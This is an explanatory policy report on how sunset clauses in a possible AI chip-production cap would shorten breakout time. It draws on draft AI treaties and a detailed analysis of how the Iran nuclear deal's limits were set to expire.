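# Sunset clauses and breakout time in agreements that limit chipmaking

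## What a cap on chipmaking, a breakout and a sunset clause are

A sunset clause ends a restriction on a set date, though the rest of the agreement may continue. Negotiators use one when a party will accept a limit for some years but not permanently. The best-known recent case is the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six powers. Most of its limits on enrichment capacity were due to expire after 10 to 15 years. States could include a similar clause in an agreement that limits advanced AI by limiting production of the computer chips it needs. Once the limit on production expired, a country could lawfully build more chip factories. With more factories, it would need less time to amass a dangerous amount of computing power if it abandoned the rest of the agreement.

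No agreement caps the production of AI chips. The closest diplomatic step is much more modest. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with a meeting due by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the dialogue covers the risks and benefits of the technology and comes with a channel for reporting incidents. Claims about sunset clauses for chip factories therefore rest on draft treaties, models and precedents from other fields.

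### How AI chips are made, and by whom

People who design AI agreements often focus on hardware because it is physical and inspectors can count it, unlike the data and algorithms that AI development also requires. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) makes this point and adds that developers cannot easily do without specialised chips, which far outperform other hardware for this purpose. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking the chips and their supply chain instead of hunting for secret data centres. The supply chain is narrow enough to watch, while secret data centres may be hard to find, and advances in distributed training could let many small ones work as a single large one.

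An AI chip starts as a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. In a chip factory, called a fab, machines build up circuits on the wafer layer by layer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints them with light of very short wavelength. The finished wafer holds many copies of the logic chip, which does the calculating. Other production lines make high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep the logic chip busy. A packaging plant joins logic and memory into one component, which is then tested and assembled into servers. The industry measures a fab's capacity in wafer starts per month, the number of wafers that enter production each month.

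Very few firms can do any of this at the leading edge. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), only the Dutch firm ASML makes EUV machines, only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips. TSMC also dominates advanced packaging, where no rival has comparable scale or yield. In 2025 most AI chips came from versions of a single TSMC process, which probably only two or three plants could run. The most important exception is China, which is building a domestic supply chain that already produces some notable AI chips.

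A leading-edge fab is also hard to hide because it is large and complex. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that a covert fab could not produce frontier AI chips today, and they expect this to hold for some years. If they are right, a government that planned to cheat on a chip agreement would have to rely mainly on its declared fabs, the ones it had reported and opened to monitoring under the agreement. The capacity of those fabs therefore matters a great deal, even while all of them comply.

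### What a cap could apply to

A capacity cap limits how much a party may produce or be equipped to produce. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists several ways states could intervene in chipmaking: watch for new fabs being built, restrict EUV machines and silicon wafers, set a maximum number of chips and send inspectors to check it, or shut fabs down and confirm the closure with satellite images and electricity readings.

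What a cap counts affects how quickly a country can raise production once the cap ends. A limit on finished chips directly restricts what people worry about. Negotiators could state it in H100-equivalents, a unit of AI computing power equal to one Nvidia H100 chip, so that chips of different designs can be added together. But a fab that runs at half speed to stay under an output limit can double its output once the limit is gone. A limit on wafer starts comes closer to the factory's real capacity, provided it covers what the lines could run and not just what they are running. Even then, some of the same production processes serve smartphones as well as AI, so a cap on AI wafers alone leaves other lines that a government might convert. A limit on tools constrains a country most, because without lithography machines it cannot simply decide to speed up production. Such a limit would also harm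 the ordinary chip industry most.

Caps on chip production are rare even among proposals. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight detailed plans for international AI agreements and found such a cap in two. Drafters more often want to restrict how people use chips. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, an older draft co-written by the AI policy campaigner Andrea Miotti, would limit the computing power used to develop an AI system.

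*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) is one of the two plans with a production cap. It proposes that the chip-producing countries agree on national quotas for high-performance chips and divide them among their manufacturers by licence. Chipmakers would log every wafer batch in a tamper-proof digital ledger, and inspectors would compare the ledger with factory output and shipping data. The paper cites as models the US Drug Enforcement Administration's annual quotas for controlled substances and OPEC's coordination of oil output. As in those cases, governments could raise or lower the quotas based on assessments of risk, demand, existing stockpiles and international relations.

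### MIRI's draft and the country that joins, builds and leaves

The other plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit whose researchers expect catastrophe if anyone uses present methods to build superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out fifteen articles for a coalition led by the United States and China. Its main measure is a ban on large AI training runs. Article VI, which covers chipmaking, is more permissive than MIRI's views might suggest. It lets production continue wherever a technical body of the coalition can monitor it, from the making of logic and memory chips through packaging and testing to the installation of each new AI chip in a declared data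 centre. Where monitoring does not work, production must halt until it does.

The optional cap appears in the article's last paragraph. The coalition's Executive Council, initially the two leading powers, "may impose limits on total annual production of AI chips". Scher and colleagues want such limits to leave room for replacing old chips and for modest expansion, while keeping any party from stockpiling so much that it could develop superintelligence soon after leaving. A sister text, If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, has nearly the same article without the cap, so the idea is tentative even among people who favour very strict controls. The cap's stated purpose is to prevent a build-up of excess production capacity, but it limits annual output, and a party could respect that limit with half its machines idle.

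Another rule in the same article does more to limit capacity. Sales of AI chips within and between member states carry a presumption of approval, but each transfer of the equipment for making them needs the consensus of the Executive Council, which has to weigh the risk that the recipient will divert the equipment or withdraw from the agreement. Scher and colleagues justify the difference by noting that an AI chip typically lasts a few years, so a mistaken sale does limited damage, whereas chipmaking equipment can keep producing new chips for many years. They find it "especially concerning" that a country could join, build up an AI chip supply chain as a member, and then withdraw.

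This worry is awkward for the draft because membership is meant to be attractive. States outside the coalition face a presumption of denial for both chips and equipment, and the notes to the article present the freedom to make and own chips as a reason to join. The more freely members can make and own chips, the more a departing member takes with it. MIRI's researchers considered banning all new AI chips if monitoring production and stopping smugglers proved infeasible. *If Anyone Builds It* explains in its notes on the article that they chose monitored production because a ban would lose the value of new chips in permitted uses, and because someone would still have to watch the fabs to see that they had stopped.

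### Breakout time and breakout margin

Scher and colleagues define breakout as an attempt by one party to create superintelligence before anyone else can stop it. Breakout time is the time from a party's decision to abandon the limits until it has a stated dangerous amount of something. For nuclear weapons, that amount is enough fissile material for one bomb, and for chips it is a set number of AI chips, counted in H100-equivalents. No chip agreement exists, so no government has had to settle on that number, and anyone who calculates a breakout time for chips has to assume one.

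Breakout time alone does not tell other states whether they are safe. They also need to notice the move and do something about it. What is left over after that is the breakout margin:

breakout margin = breakout time − (detection time + response time)

In an invented example, a country would need 18 months to produce the dangerous number of chips, and other governments would need 3 months to detect the move and 9 months to apply effective pressure. The margin is 18 − (3 + 9) = 6 months. If the country adds fabs until its breakout time is 10 months and nothing else changes, the margin becomes 10 − 12 = −2 months, so the pressure takes effect two months after the country has the chips. The margin deserves more attention than the breakout time because cutting the breakout time by less than half can eliminate the whole margin.

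Response time is easy to underestimate. Under MIRI's draft, an accused party has five days to answer an inquiry, and the coalition can order inspections and call for sanctions, asset restrictions and visa bans. Cyber or military action against the facilities is the last resort. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains these steps in plain language. Sanctions take time to have an effect, and a government considering force will want to be sure of its evidence, so most of the response time would probably go to persuasion and politics.

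Breakout also takes less time if the agreement leaves AI chips and the plants that make them in place. Scher and colleagues concede that their design does this and could be criticized for making breakout too quick. They estimate that if states dismantled both, a country might need a decade or more to build the necessary infrastructure. They accept the shorter time so that existing AI can stay in use, and trust that strong verification and a willingness to enforce will make up for it. That trust may be reasonable while the declared fabs stay small, but it becomes harder to defend as they grow.

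### Expiry, withdrawal and collapse

A limit on chipmaking could end because it expires, because a party lawfully withdraws, or because a party breaks the rules and the agreement collapses. All three can leave the same fabs in the same places, but they differ in what the other parties learn and when they learn it.

Withdrawal is a party's lawful exit before the restrictions expire, usually after a notice period. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveys how treaties handle it. Finke is concerned with a cap on AI training, but the same law applies to a cap on fabs. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party may leave in the way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the others consent. If a treaty has no clause on ending or leaving, no party may withdraw unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right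 to. A party can also plead a fundamental change of circumstances, though the conditions are narrow. Finke thinks the most likely case for AI is that a country outside the agreement gains a realistic chance of overtaking those inside. Some treaties, including the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, require a departing state to disclose the extraordinary events behind its decision.

A withdrawing state thus warns the others, who can start to prepare on the day the notice arrives. MIRI's draft would also use its 12-month notice period to make sure that the departing state does not keep the means to build superintelligence.

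An agreement may collapse without warning, but collapse involves a breach that other governments can cite when they ask for sanctions. For example, inspectors might find undeclared wafers or be refused entry to a factory. Whether a case counts as collapse or withdrawal can be disputed, but either one is obvious when it happens. North Korea announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognise that exit as legitimate.

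A fixed time limit has advantages for negotiators. Finke rates it highly on verifiability, since nobody can dispute whether a date has come, and on feasibility and precedent as well. But once the date passes, a party can order lithography machines and start building new fabs without breaking any rule, perhaps for entirely commercial reasons. Because the sunset clause has ended only the cap, inspectors may still be on site, and they may count every wafer correctly. Better monitoring would not help, because there is no violation to detect. Other governments would also have no breach to cite if they wanted to respond while the fabs were still being built.

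Suppose the same party decides some years later to break its remaining duties, for instance by moving its chips out of the monitored data centres. Inspectors may spot this violation as quickly as before, but the party now starts with the larger fabs. In the example above, the country needs only 10 months, while the other governments still need 12.

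## How the Iran deal's limits were timed to end, and what that did to breakout time

The JCPOA's limits on uranium enrichment were to lapse in stages, some of the monitoring was to run for up to 25 years, and a few duties had no end date. To estimate Iran's breakout time in a given year, analysts had to work out which limits would still apply and how much equipment Iran could lawfully own by then. Several groups published estimates, which varied widely. The later stages were never carried out as planned, because the United States left the deal in 2018 and Iran began to breach it in 2019, but one can still calculate what they would have allowed.

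Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. According to physicist John Holdren's *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* (2026), most power reactors use fuel with about 5% uranium-235, while weapon designers prefer about 93%. To raise the share, Iran feeds uranium hexafluoride, a gas, into centrifuges that spin fast enough to push the slightly heavier uranium-238 outwards. One centrifuge raises the share very little, so engineers connect many in cascades. Iran's oldest model is the IR-1, and the later IR-2m, IR-4, IR-6 and IR-8 are more powerful.

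### What ended when

In the deal's text, the E3/EU+3 and Iran's *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015), most terms run from Implementation Day, which fell on 16 January 2016. ("E3/EU+3" means the six powers together with the European Union.) The main limits and duties were these:

| Limit or duty | Term in the deal | Resulting date |
|---|---|---|
| At most 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges enriching uranium, all at Natanz | 10 years | Ends January 2026 |
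| Production of IR-6 and IR-8 centrifuges without rotors, up to 200 of each a year | Allowed from the end of year 8 | Starts January 2024 |
| Tests of up to 30 IR-6 and 30 IR-8 centrifuges | Allowed from year 8½ | Starts July 2024 |
| Production of complete IR-6 and IR-8 centrifuges at the same rate | Allowed after year 10 | Starts January 2026 |
| Enrichment to no more than 3.67% | 15 years | Ends January 2031 |
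| Stock of no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium hexafluoride | 15 years | Ends January 2031 |
| No enrichment at the underground Fordow plant | 15 years | Ends January 2031 |
| Surveillance of centrifuge rotor tubes and bellows | 20 years | Ends January 2036 |
| Monitoring of uranium ore concentrate | 25 years | Ends January 2041 |
| No nuclear weapons, and no work on their design such as computer models of nuclear explosives | None | No end |

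The Iran Primer's *Timing of Key Sunsets in Nuclear Deal* gives nearly the same calendar, but dates the first production of IR-6 and IR-8 parts to July 2024, half a year later than the deal's text does.

The cap on centrifuges was set to end five years before the limits on enriched uranium. After January 2031, the deal would no longer have limited how many centrifuges Iran ran, how much enriched uranium it kept, or how highly it enriched that uranium. Inspectors would still have counted its centrifuge rotors and tracked its uranium ore, and the ban on nuclear weapons would still have applied.

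### Where the one-year figure comes from

The US administration said it had designed the deal to keep Iran at least 12 months from having enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Under the 2013 interim agreement, that time was two to three months, according to the Arms Control Association's *Section 3*. Both figures exclude the time needed to turn the uranium gas into metal, shape it and build it into a warhead, which the association expects to take several months or longer (*Appendix D*). The association also thinks a country is very unlikely to break out for a single bomb. Analysts focus on the uranium because it is the hardest part to make and the easiest to observe.

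The standard measure of enrichment effort is the separative work unit (SWU), and the basic sum is short:

breakout time = SWU needed for one bomb ÷ (number of centrifuges × SWU per centrifuge per year)

The SWU needed depend on the amounts of uranium that go in and come out, and on their uranium-235 content. Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, give the formula. P, W and F stand for the kilograms of product, waste and feed, and x for the share of uranium-235 in each:

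SWU = P × V(x of product) + W × V(x of waste) − F × V(x of feed)

where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln[x ÷ (1 − x)]

Holdren assumes that natural uranium is 0.7% uranium-235, the product 93% and the waste 0.3%. One kilogram of product then takes about 232 kg of natural uranium and leaves about 231 kg of waste. The formula gives 2.2 + 1,331.7 − 1,132.2, or about 202 SWU. An implosion bomb needs about 25 kg of this product, so one bomb takes 25 × 202 = 5,050 SWU. Holdren puts the output of Iran's oldest centrifuges at 0.8 to 1 SWU a year. At 1 SWU each, 5,060 of them produce 5,060 SWU a year, so the breakout time is almost exactly one year.

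Lincy and Milhollin (2015), in *Iran's Nuclear Potential before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement*, also estimate a year, but from different inputs. They assume a smaller bomb than Holdren does, with 16 kg of uranium in its finished core, and estimate that it would require about 4,000 SWU. They also assume a weaker centrifuge, at 0.79 SWU a year, based on production data from Natanz. At that rate, 5,060 centrifuges would produce 3,997 SWU in 12 months. The two estimates match partly by luck, since the smaller bomb would take nine and a half months with Holdren's best IR-1, and Holdren's larger bomb would take 15 months with the weaker IR-1.

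Both calculations start from natural uranium and ignore the 300 kg of low-enriched gas that Iran could keep. The US government's estimate of more than 12 months did include that stock, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran's Long-Term Centrifuge Enrichment Plan* (2016). The gas contains about 203 kg of uranium, and Iran would already have spent about 960 SWU enriching it to 3.67%, by the formula above. That leaves about 4,090 SWU. At 1 SWU per machine per year, 5,060 IR-1s would need a little under ten months, and at 0.79 just over 12. The official estimate is therefore plausible if the machines performed as they had at Natanz, but somewhat too long if Iran could make them run better.

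A breakout time of one year was possible only because the permitted plant was so small. In July 2014, during the negotiations, Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, said that according to Iranian officials the country needed 190,000 SWU, though perhaps not within the next five years (remarks printed in The Iran Primer's *Latest on Nuke Talks*, 2014). The officials said this was to fuel the power reactor at Bushehr once a supply contract with Russia ended in 2021. King's College London's *How big is 190,000 SWU?* (2014) found the number odd, since experts put the reactor's need at about 100,000, but also noted that 190,000 is very small by world standards. Yet a plant with a capacity of 190,000 SWU a year could do the 5,050 SWU needed for one bomb in about ten days, and a plant with a capacity of 100,000 could do it in about 18.

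The negotiators foresaw commercial enrichment. In the deal's preface, they wrote that the initial limits would give way to gradual growth towards "a commercial programme for exclusively peaceful purposes".

### How a stock of enriched uranium shortens the time

Most of the work of enrichment goes into the early steps, when most of the uranium-238 is removed. Holdren calculates that 5% reactor fuel has already received 71% of the work needed to reach 93%. Making a kilogram of weapons-grade uranium from that fuel takes 58 SWU, compared with 202 from natural uranium. A bomb's worth takes 1,450 SWU instead of 5,050, which the same 5,060 IR-1s would do in about three and a half months. Lincy and Milhollin calculate 2.9 months, assuming a smaller bomb and a starting enrichment of 3.5%.

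This shortcut requires enough low-enriched uranium to start with, and the stock limit kept Iran well short of that amount. Lincy and Milhollin estimate that one bomb requires 1,053 kg of low-enriched hexafluoride, about three and a half times the permitted 300 kg. But in his Senate testimony, *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA)*, Albright (2015) expected about 5,000 IR-1s to produce roughly 100 kg a month. At that rate, Iran could have made the missing 753 kg in under eight months.

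The deal kept the stock limit for five years longer than the centrifuge limit, which prevented a sharp drop in breakout time. If both limits had ended in year 10, Iran's breakout time could have fallen from 12 months to about three before the end of year 11, even if Iran had added no centrifuges.

### The confidential plan for years 9 to 13

The public text of the deal gave few details about the years after the 5,060-centrifuge limit ended. It referred to a long-term enrichment plan that Iran would submit to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors would confirm each year that Iran was following it. The six powers received copies, but nobody published the plan. The Associated Press obtained it in July 2016, and Jahn (2016) reported its contents in *Document Shows Less Limits on Iran Nuke Work*. Iran then asked the IAEA to review how it protected sensitive information,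 and the agency denied leaking the document, according to *Iran Requests IAEA Review Security* (Davenport, 2016). The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group that Albright heads, also saw a copy and quoted it section by section in August.

For the first eight years, the plan mostly repeated limits that were already public. At the end of year 8, Iran would begin to expand its centrifuge factories and make IR-6 and IR-8 machines without rotors, which cannot enrich uranium without them. The large change came in years 11 to 13, when Iran would install between 2,500 and 3,500 IR-2m and IR-4 centrifuges at a "roughly linear rate" while retiring its IR-1s. From the second half of year 12, it would also test one full cascade of up to 150 IR-6s and another of up to 84 IR-8s.

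Iran could install 3,500 IR-2m and IR-4 machines if each delivered 3.6 SWU a year or less, or 2,500 if each delivered 5 or more, with the limit falling proportionally in between. Both limits work out to about 12,500 SWU a year. For the IR-6 and IR-8, the Institute assumed that a machine in a cascade achieves 80% of its theoretical output, which adds 975 SWU for the IR-6s and 1,092 for the IR-8s. The total is 14,567 SWU a year. Iran's capacity in the first decade was 4,500 to 5,060, so the plan would have roughly tripled it. The Institute therefore divided the official breakout time of 12 months by three to get an estimate of four months at the end of year 13.

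The total is less certain because the plan describes the growth in capacity as "including the capacity of full-scale lead cascades". This might mean that the 12,500 SWU already included the IR-6 and IR-8 cascades, in which case the breakout time at the end of year 13 would be closer to five months.

Breakout time would have fallen gradually. Scaling the official 12 months by capacity, as the Institute did, gives about eight months at the end of year 11, five or six at the end of year 12 and four or five at the end of year 13. State Department spokesperson Mark Toner responded to the leak by saying that breakout time "does not go off a cliff" after year 10 and would not halve by year 11, CBS News reported. The plan supports both statements. Iran had to spread the new centrifuges over three years, and it could not build up a large stock at the same time because the 300 kg limit still applied.

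The deal's other restrictions did less to slow Iran down. Until year 15 Iran could enrich only at Natanz, but that plant had room for more than 50,000 centrifuges, according to Iran Watch's *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline*. Iran's enrichment plan ran only to year 13. The US energy secretary, Ernest Moniz, told Jahn that Iran would then be free to install any number of advanced centrifuges. The Institute was slightly less pessimistic. It read the deal's text as limiting production of the IR-6 and IR-8 to 200 of each a year until year 15, but found no such limit on the IR-2m or IR-4.

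### Why the published estimates differ

The main disagreement about breakout time in the first decade concerned centrifuges in storage. Iran had to take about 1,000 IR-2m centrifuges out of service but not destroy them, and they stayed at Natanz under IAEA monitoring. The Institute thought Iran would probably reinstall them in a breakout, which would cut the time from 12 months to seven. A simple calculation gives about the same result. At 3.7 SWU each, the 1,000 machines would add about 3,700 SWU to the IR-1s' 5,060, which would proportionally reduce 12 months to just under seven. This calculation leaves out the time needed to reinstall the machines, so seven months may be a little short. But the official estimate ignored the stored machines altogether, which seems harder to defend.

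For years 11 to 13, most of the differences come from how much each group knew about the plan. The Arms Control Association wrote that Iran's overall enrichment capacity would stay the same during those years, but the plan sets out a steady expansion. The association was right about the first ten years, and The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran deal add-on will relax nuclear restrictions after Year 10, report says* quotes Moniz as explaining that the one-year minimum breakout time was meant for that decade.

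The Associated Press estimated that breakout time would fall to six months because the new machines would let Iran enrich at more than twice the earlier rate, according to FOX61's *Secret document lifts Iran nuke constraints in just over 10 years* (2016). In August 2015, the Institute had also estimated six months for year 13, based on conversations with American and European officials. A year later, it lowered its estimate to four months because the plan gave exact numbers of centrifuges. It conceded that simple scaling may make breakout look faster than it would be, and that the new machines might not work well. The IR-4, for instance, has a carbon fibre bellows, which cracks more easily than the usual steel one.

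The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* put breakout time at about ten weeks from year 13. Its analysts had not seen the plan, so they assumed that Iran would install all the centrifuges the public text allowed it to produce, which were 200 IR-6s and 200 IR-8s a year from the end of year 8. They counted an IR-6 as 5 IR-1s and an IR-8 as 17, so each year's production equalled 4,400 IR-1s. After five years Iran would have had the equivalent of about 27,000 IR-1s, which does give a breakout time of ten weeks. But the plan allowed only 234 of these advanced machines to enrich uranium by year 13, and the total capacity it permitted was little more than half of what the Center assumed. Four or five months is therefore a better estimate for year 13.

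Estimates of breakout time after year 15 are all very short, and they differ mainly in how fast Iran is expected to build. The Center calculated less than three weeks in year 16 if Iran had the equivalent of at least 35,000 IR-1 centrifuges and 1,800 kg of low-enriched uranium. Albright told the Senate that breakout time could shrink to "just days". President Obama had said, in defence of the preliminary agreement, that it would be almost zero by years 13 to 15. That was probably a few years too early, since the stock limit was to apply until the end of year 15.

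The dependence on both capacity and stock is easiest to see side by side. Using Holdren's figures for a bomb of 25 kg, the time for enrichment alone would be:

| Capacity in SWU a year | From natural uranium | From 5% uranium | From 60% uranium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,060 (limit in the first decade) | 12 months | 3½ months | 10 days |
| 14,567 (the Institute's total for year 13) | 4 months | 5 weeks | 3 days |
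| 100,000 (experts' estimate for Bushehr) | 18 days | 5 days | Under a day |
| 190,000 (Khamenei's figure) | 10 days | 3 days | Under a day |

A country starting with enriched uranium would need about 490 kg at 5% or 39 kg at 60%. Iran Watch uses different assumptions and finds similar proportions. It estimates that producing fuel for five weapons takes 19,464 SWU from natural uranium, 5,987 from uranium enriched to about 5% and 561 from uranium enriched to about 60%.

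From January 2031 Iran could have moved down and to the right in this table at the same time, by adding enrichment capacity and building up a larger and more highly enriched stock of uranium. According to the Institute, it intended to build up quickly to 100,000 SWU a year after year 13. With that capacity and a stock of reactor fuel, breakout would take five days of enrichment, so Albright's "just days" is a fair description. Even the original 5,060 IR-1s would need only about ten days if Iran first accumulated enough uranium at 60%. The limits on the stock's size and enrichment level, which lapsed on the same day, therefore mattered as much as the limit on centrifuges. The staggered dates produced a gradual decline in breakout time in years 11 to 13, but after year 15 it could have fallen much faster.

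The shortest times in the table are theoretical because they leave out the short time a plant needs to change over. A centrifuge contains only a few grams of gas, and Wood and colleagues explain that operators can flush a machine in less than an hour. They can feed a fuel plant's own product back into it and begin converting that product to weapons-grade uranium within days. A few days of preparation make no real difference when enrichment takes a year, but they may double the total when it takes five days.

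### Better centrifuges and the shrinking margin

Under the plan, Iran's capacity would have tripled while its number of centrifuges fell from 5,060 to between about 2,700 and 3,700. A limit on the number of centrifuges alone would not have restricted this growth. If the deal had allowed 5,060 machines of any type, Iran could have replaced each IR-1 with an IR-2m at 3.7 SWU and reached a breakout time of just over three months. The negotiators prevented this by specifying the model as well as the number, and for years 11 to 13 they counted machines by their output.

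Even that rule had a weakness, the Institute noticed, because it allowed 2,500 machines for any output of 5 SWU "or greater". A centrifuge's output rises in proportion to its length and, in practice, with roughly the square of its rotor's speed at the rim, according to Wood and colleagues. Iran could therefore raise the IR-4's output from 3.8 SWU to 6 by spinning the rotor about a quarter faster. It could still install 2,500 of the machines, which would give it 15,000 SWU a year instead of the 12,500 it would have at 5 SWU each. The Institute considered such an improvement difficult but achievable. Another clause adjusted the number of machines every eight months if their measured performance changed. That might have prevented the increase, but the plan did not explain how the two rules would work together.

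Research also continued while the cap applied. From the start of the deal, Iran could test small numbers of IR-6 and IR-8 centrifuges, as long as it remixed the enriched and depleted uranium afterwards. The tests added nothing to its stock, and breakout time barely changed in those years, but they prepared the machines that Iran would install later. As of 2016, the IR-8 had not enriched any uranium. The Institute expected it to deliver about 13 SWU a year, as much as 13 or more IR-1s.

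The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iranian Breakout Study Drastically Underestimates Time to Nuclear Weapon* estimated that most international responses, including military ones, take at least 6 to 12 months to organise. A breakout time of 12 months therefore leaves a breakout margin of at most six months. With a breakout time of four months, the margin is between −2 and −8 months, even if inspectors notice the breakout on the first day.

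The Bipartisan Policy Center was much less demanding. It treated any breakout time above about four weeks as sufficient, on the grounds that the deal gave the parties 30 days to settle a dispute. But the deal's procedure for bringing back UN sanctions could take 65 days. The parties' Joint Commission had 15 days to resolve a complaint, foreign ministers or an advisory board had another 15, and the Commission then had up to 5 more. If the complaint went to the Security Council, the old sanctions would return after a further 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. The sanctions would only then begin to have an effect, so six to 12 months seems much closer to the time an effective response would need.

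Better centrifuges can also reduce the margin by making a secret plant harder to find. Iran Watch's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* notes that more powerful models allow such plants to be smaller. At 13 SWU each, about 390 IR-8s could produce a bomb's worth from natural uranium in a year, compared with more than 5,000 IR-1s. Albright judged that Iran could probably not hide a plant with thousands of centrifuges, but might be able to clear out one with up to a few hundred advanced machines within the 24 days that the deal allowed before inspectors had to gain access. Such a plant would still need rotors and uranium, which would have been difficult to obtain unnoticed while rotors were under surveillance until 2036 and ore until 2041. That surveillance would not have limited the lawful growth of the declared plant at Natanz.

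## The argument over the Iran deal's end dates and what happened to it

Critics attacked the JCPOA's end dates before negotiators had finished the text. They argued that expiry would legalise an industrial enrichment programme with a breakout time near zero. Supporters answered that the most important duties would never expire, and that Iran would not have accepted permanent limits. The deal collapsed before anyone could see which side was right. In 2026, after a second war, the United States and Iran were bargaining over an end date for a complete halt to enrichment.

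### The critics' case

Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, made this argument to the US Congress in March 2015, four months before the deal was complete. He said that nearly all the restrictions would expire in about a decade, and that Iran could then build enough enrichment capacity to make the fuel for a whole nuclear arsenal within weeks of deciding to. He also said that Khamenei wanted 190,000 centrifuges, but Khamenei's figure was 190,000 separative work units (SWU), which would take about 190,000 IR-1 centrifuges or fewer than 15,000 IR-8s. Netanyahu wanted the restrictions to stay until Iran stopped attacking its neighbours, supporting terrorism and threatening to destroy Israel.

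Some Democratic senators broke with their own president over the deal's end dates. Chuck Schumer wrote in August 2015 that Iran only had to be patient, and that after ten years it could be very close to a weapon, with a programme that the United States and other countries had endorsed. He thought the nuclear terms might be slightly better than no deal for the first ten years and worse after that. Robert Menendez wanted the limits to last at least 20 years, about as long as he believed Iran had deceived the world. Henry Kissinger and George Shultz, both former secretaries of state, argued in The Wall Street Journal that talks meant to deny Iran the capability to build an arsenal had ended by conceding that capability, with some restraint for the first ten years.

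The critics' favourite quotation came from President Barack Obama, who told NPR in April 2015 that a more relevant fear concerned years 13 to 15, when Iran would have advanced centrifuges and breakout times "would have shrunk almost down to zero". Marie Harf, a State Department spokesperson, then said that his words were a little mixed up and that he had meant a future without a deal. Her explanation is hard to reconcile with the rest of his answer, in which he went on to say that the deal bought more than a decade of assurance, that breakout times might be much shorter in years 13 and 14, and that the United States would by then know far more about Iran's programme. He seems to have been describing the deal and defending it.

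Most of the critics expected the danger too early. Schumer, for example, expected it after ten years rather than 15. Under Iran's confidential enrichment plan, breakout time would still have been four or five months at the end of year 13, and it could have fallen to days only after January 2031. But the critics were right about what could happen after that, and the administration had no calculation for those years that contradicted them.

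Schumer's remark about endorsement deserves more attention than it got. After January 2031, the deal would have let Iran enrich uranium to 60% or higher, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty also allows this as long as inspectors can account for the material. Other governments might have had no violation to cite until Iran diverted uranium that was already close to weapons grade. A lawful expansion of chip fabs would create the same difficulty.

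In January 2018, President Donald Trump demanded that Congress and the European parties fix the deal with provisions that never expired. American and European diplomats negotiated for several months and made progress on other points, but could not agree on the end dates. In his withdrawal speech on 8 May, Trump called the sunset provisions "totally unacceptable" and said that Iran could soon reach the verge of a breakout even if it complied fully. He also predicted that Iran's neighbours would want weapons of their own by then.

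### Why the bargain included end dates

The end dates go back to the interim agreement of November 2013, nearly two years before the JCPOA. Under the interim agreement, the final deal would have a fixed long-term duration, after which the other parties would treat Iran's programme like that of any other non-nuclear-weapon member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty recognises a right to peaceful nuclear energy, which Iran takes to include enrichment. Japan and Brazil, for example, enrich uranium under inspection with no cap on capacity. Iran agreed to some years of special limits in return for sanctions relief and the prospect of ordinary status.

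The JCPOA's preface expressed the same idea in its plan for gradual growth towards a commercial programme. Under this reading, the restricted years were a probation in which Iran would build confidence that its aims were peaceful. A permanent cap would have denied it the ordinary status it was bargaining for. Negotiators could have lengthened the term, but they could not have removed the end dates without changing the rest of the deal.

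Probation normally ends with an assessment, but the JCPOA required very little. Some sanctions would end after eight years, or sooner if the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material in Iran was in peaceful use. The end of the cap on centrifuges depended only on the date. Iran also did not have to show that it needed the extra fuel, and its commercial case was weak, since it had only one power reactor, which Russia supplied with fuel.

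In *The U.S.-Iran MOU Is a Welcome Step*, Davenport (2026) recommends that Iran resume enrichment only for a "demonstrated practical need", at reactor-grade levels and under closer monitoring. Iran had already moved some way in this direction. In February 2026, it proposed to pause enrichment for several years and then resume it based on the fuel needed for certain planned research reactors, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran*, which relies on officials who knew the proposal's contents.

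### How well the defence holds up

Obama gave the fullest defence in a speech at American University in August 2015. He said that inspections and the bans on nuclear weapons and weapons research were all permanent. This was broadly true, though some of the strongest inspection rights were temporary. For example, the right of inspectors to visit Natanz every day on request would have lapsed after 15 years, along with the limits on enriched uranium. Even daily inspections would not have helped much by then, because breakout would have taken days and an international response takes months.

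Inspections also depend on the country's continued cooperation. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, a set of more intrusive inspection rules, in February 2021. *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (Davenport, 2026) reports that Iran suspended all cooperation with the IAEA after the war of June 2025 and kept inspectors out of the bombed sites. These steps show that a country can suddenly stop meeting an obligation that has no end date. They do not show that Iran would have expelled inspectors from a working agreement, because the United States had left the deal before the first step and had bombed Iranian plants before the second.

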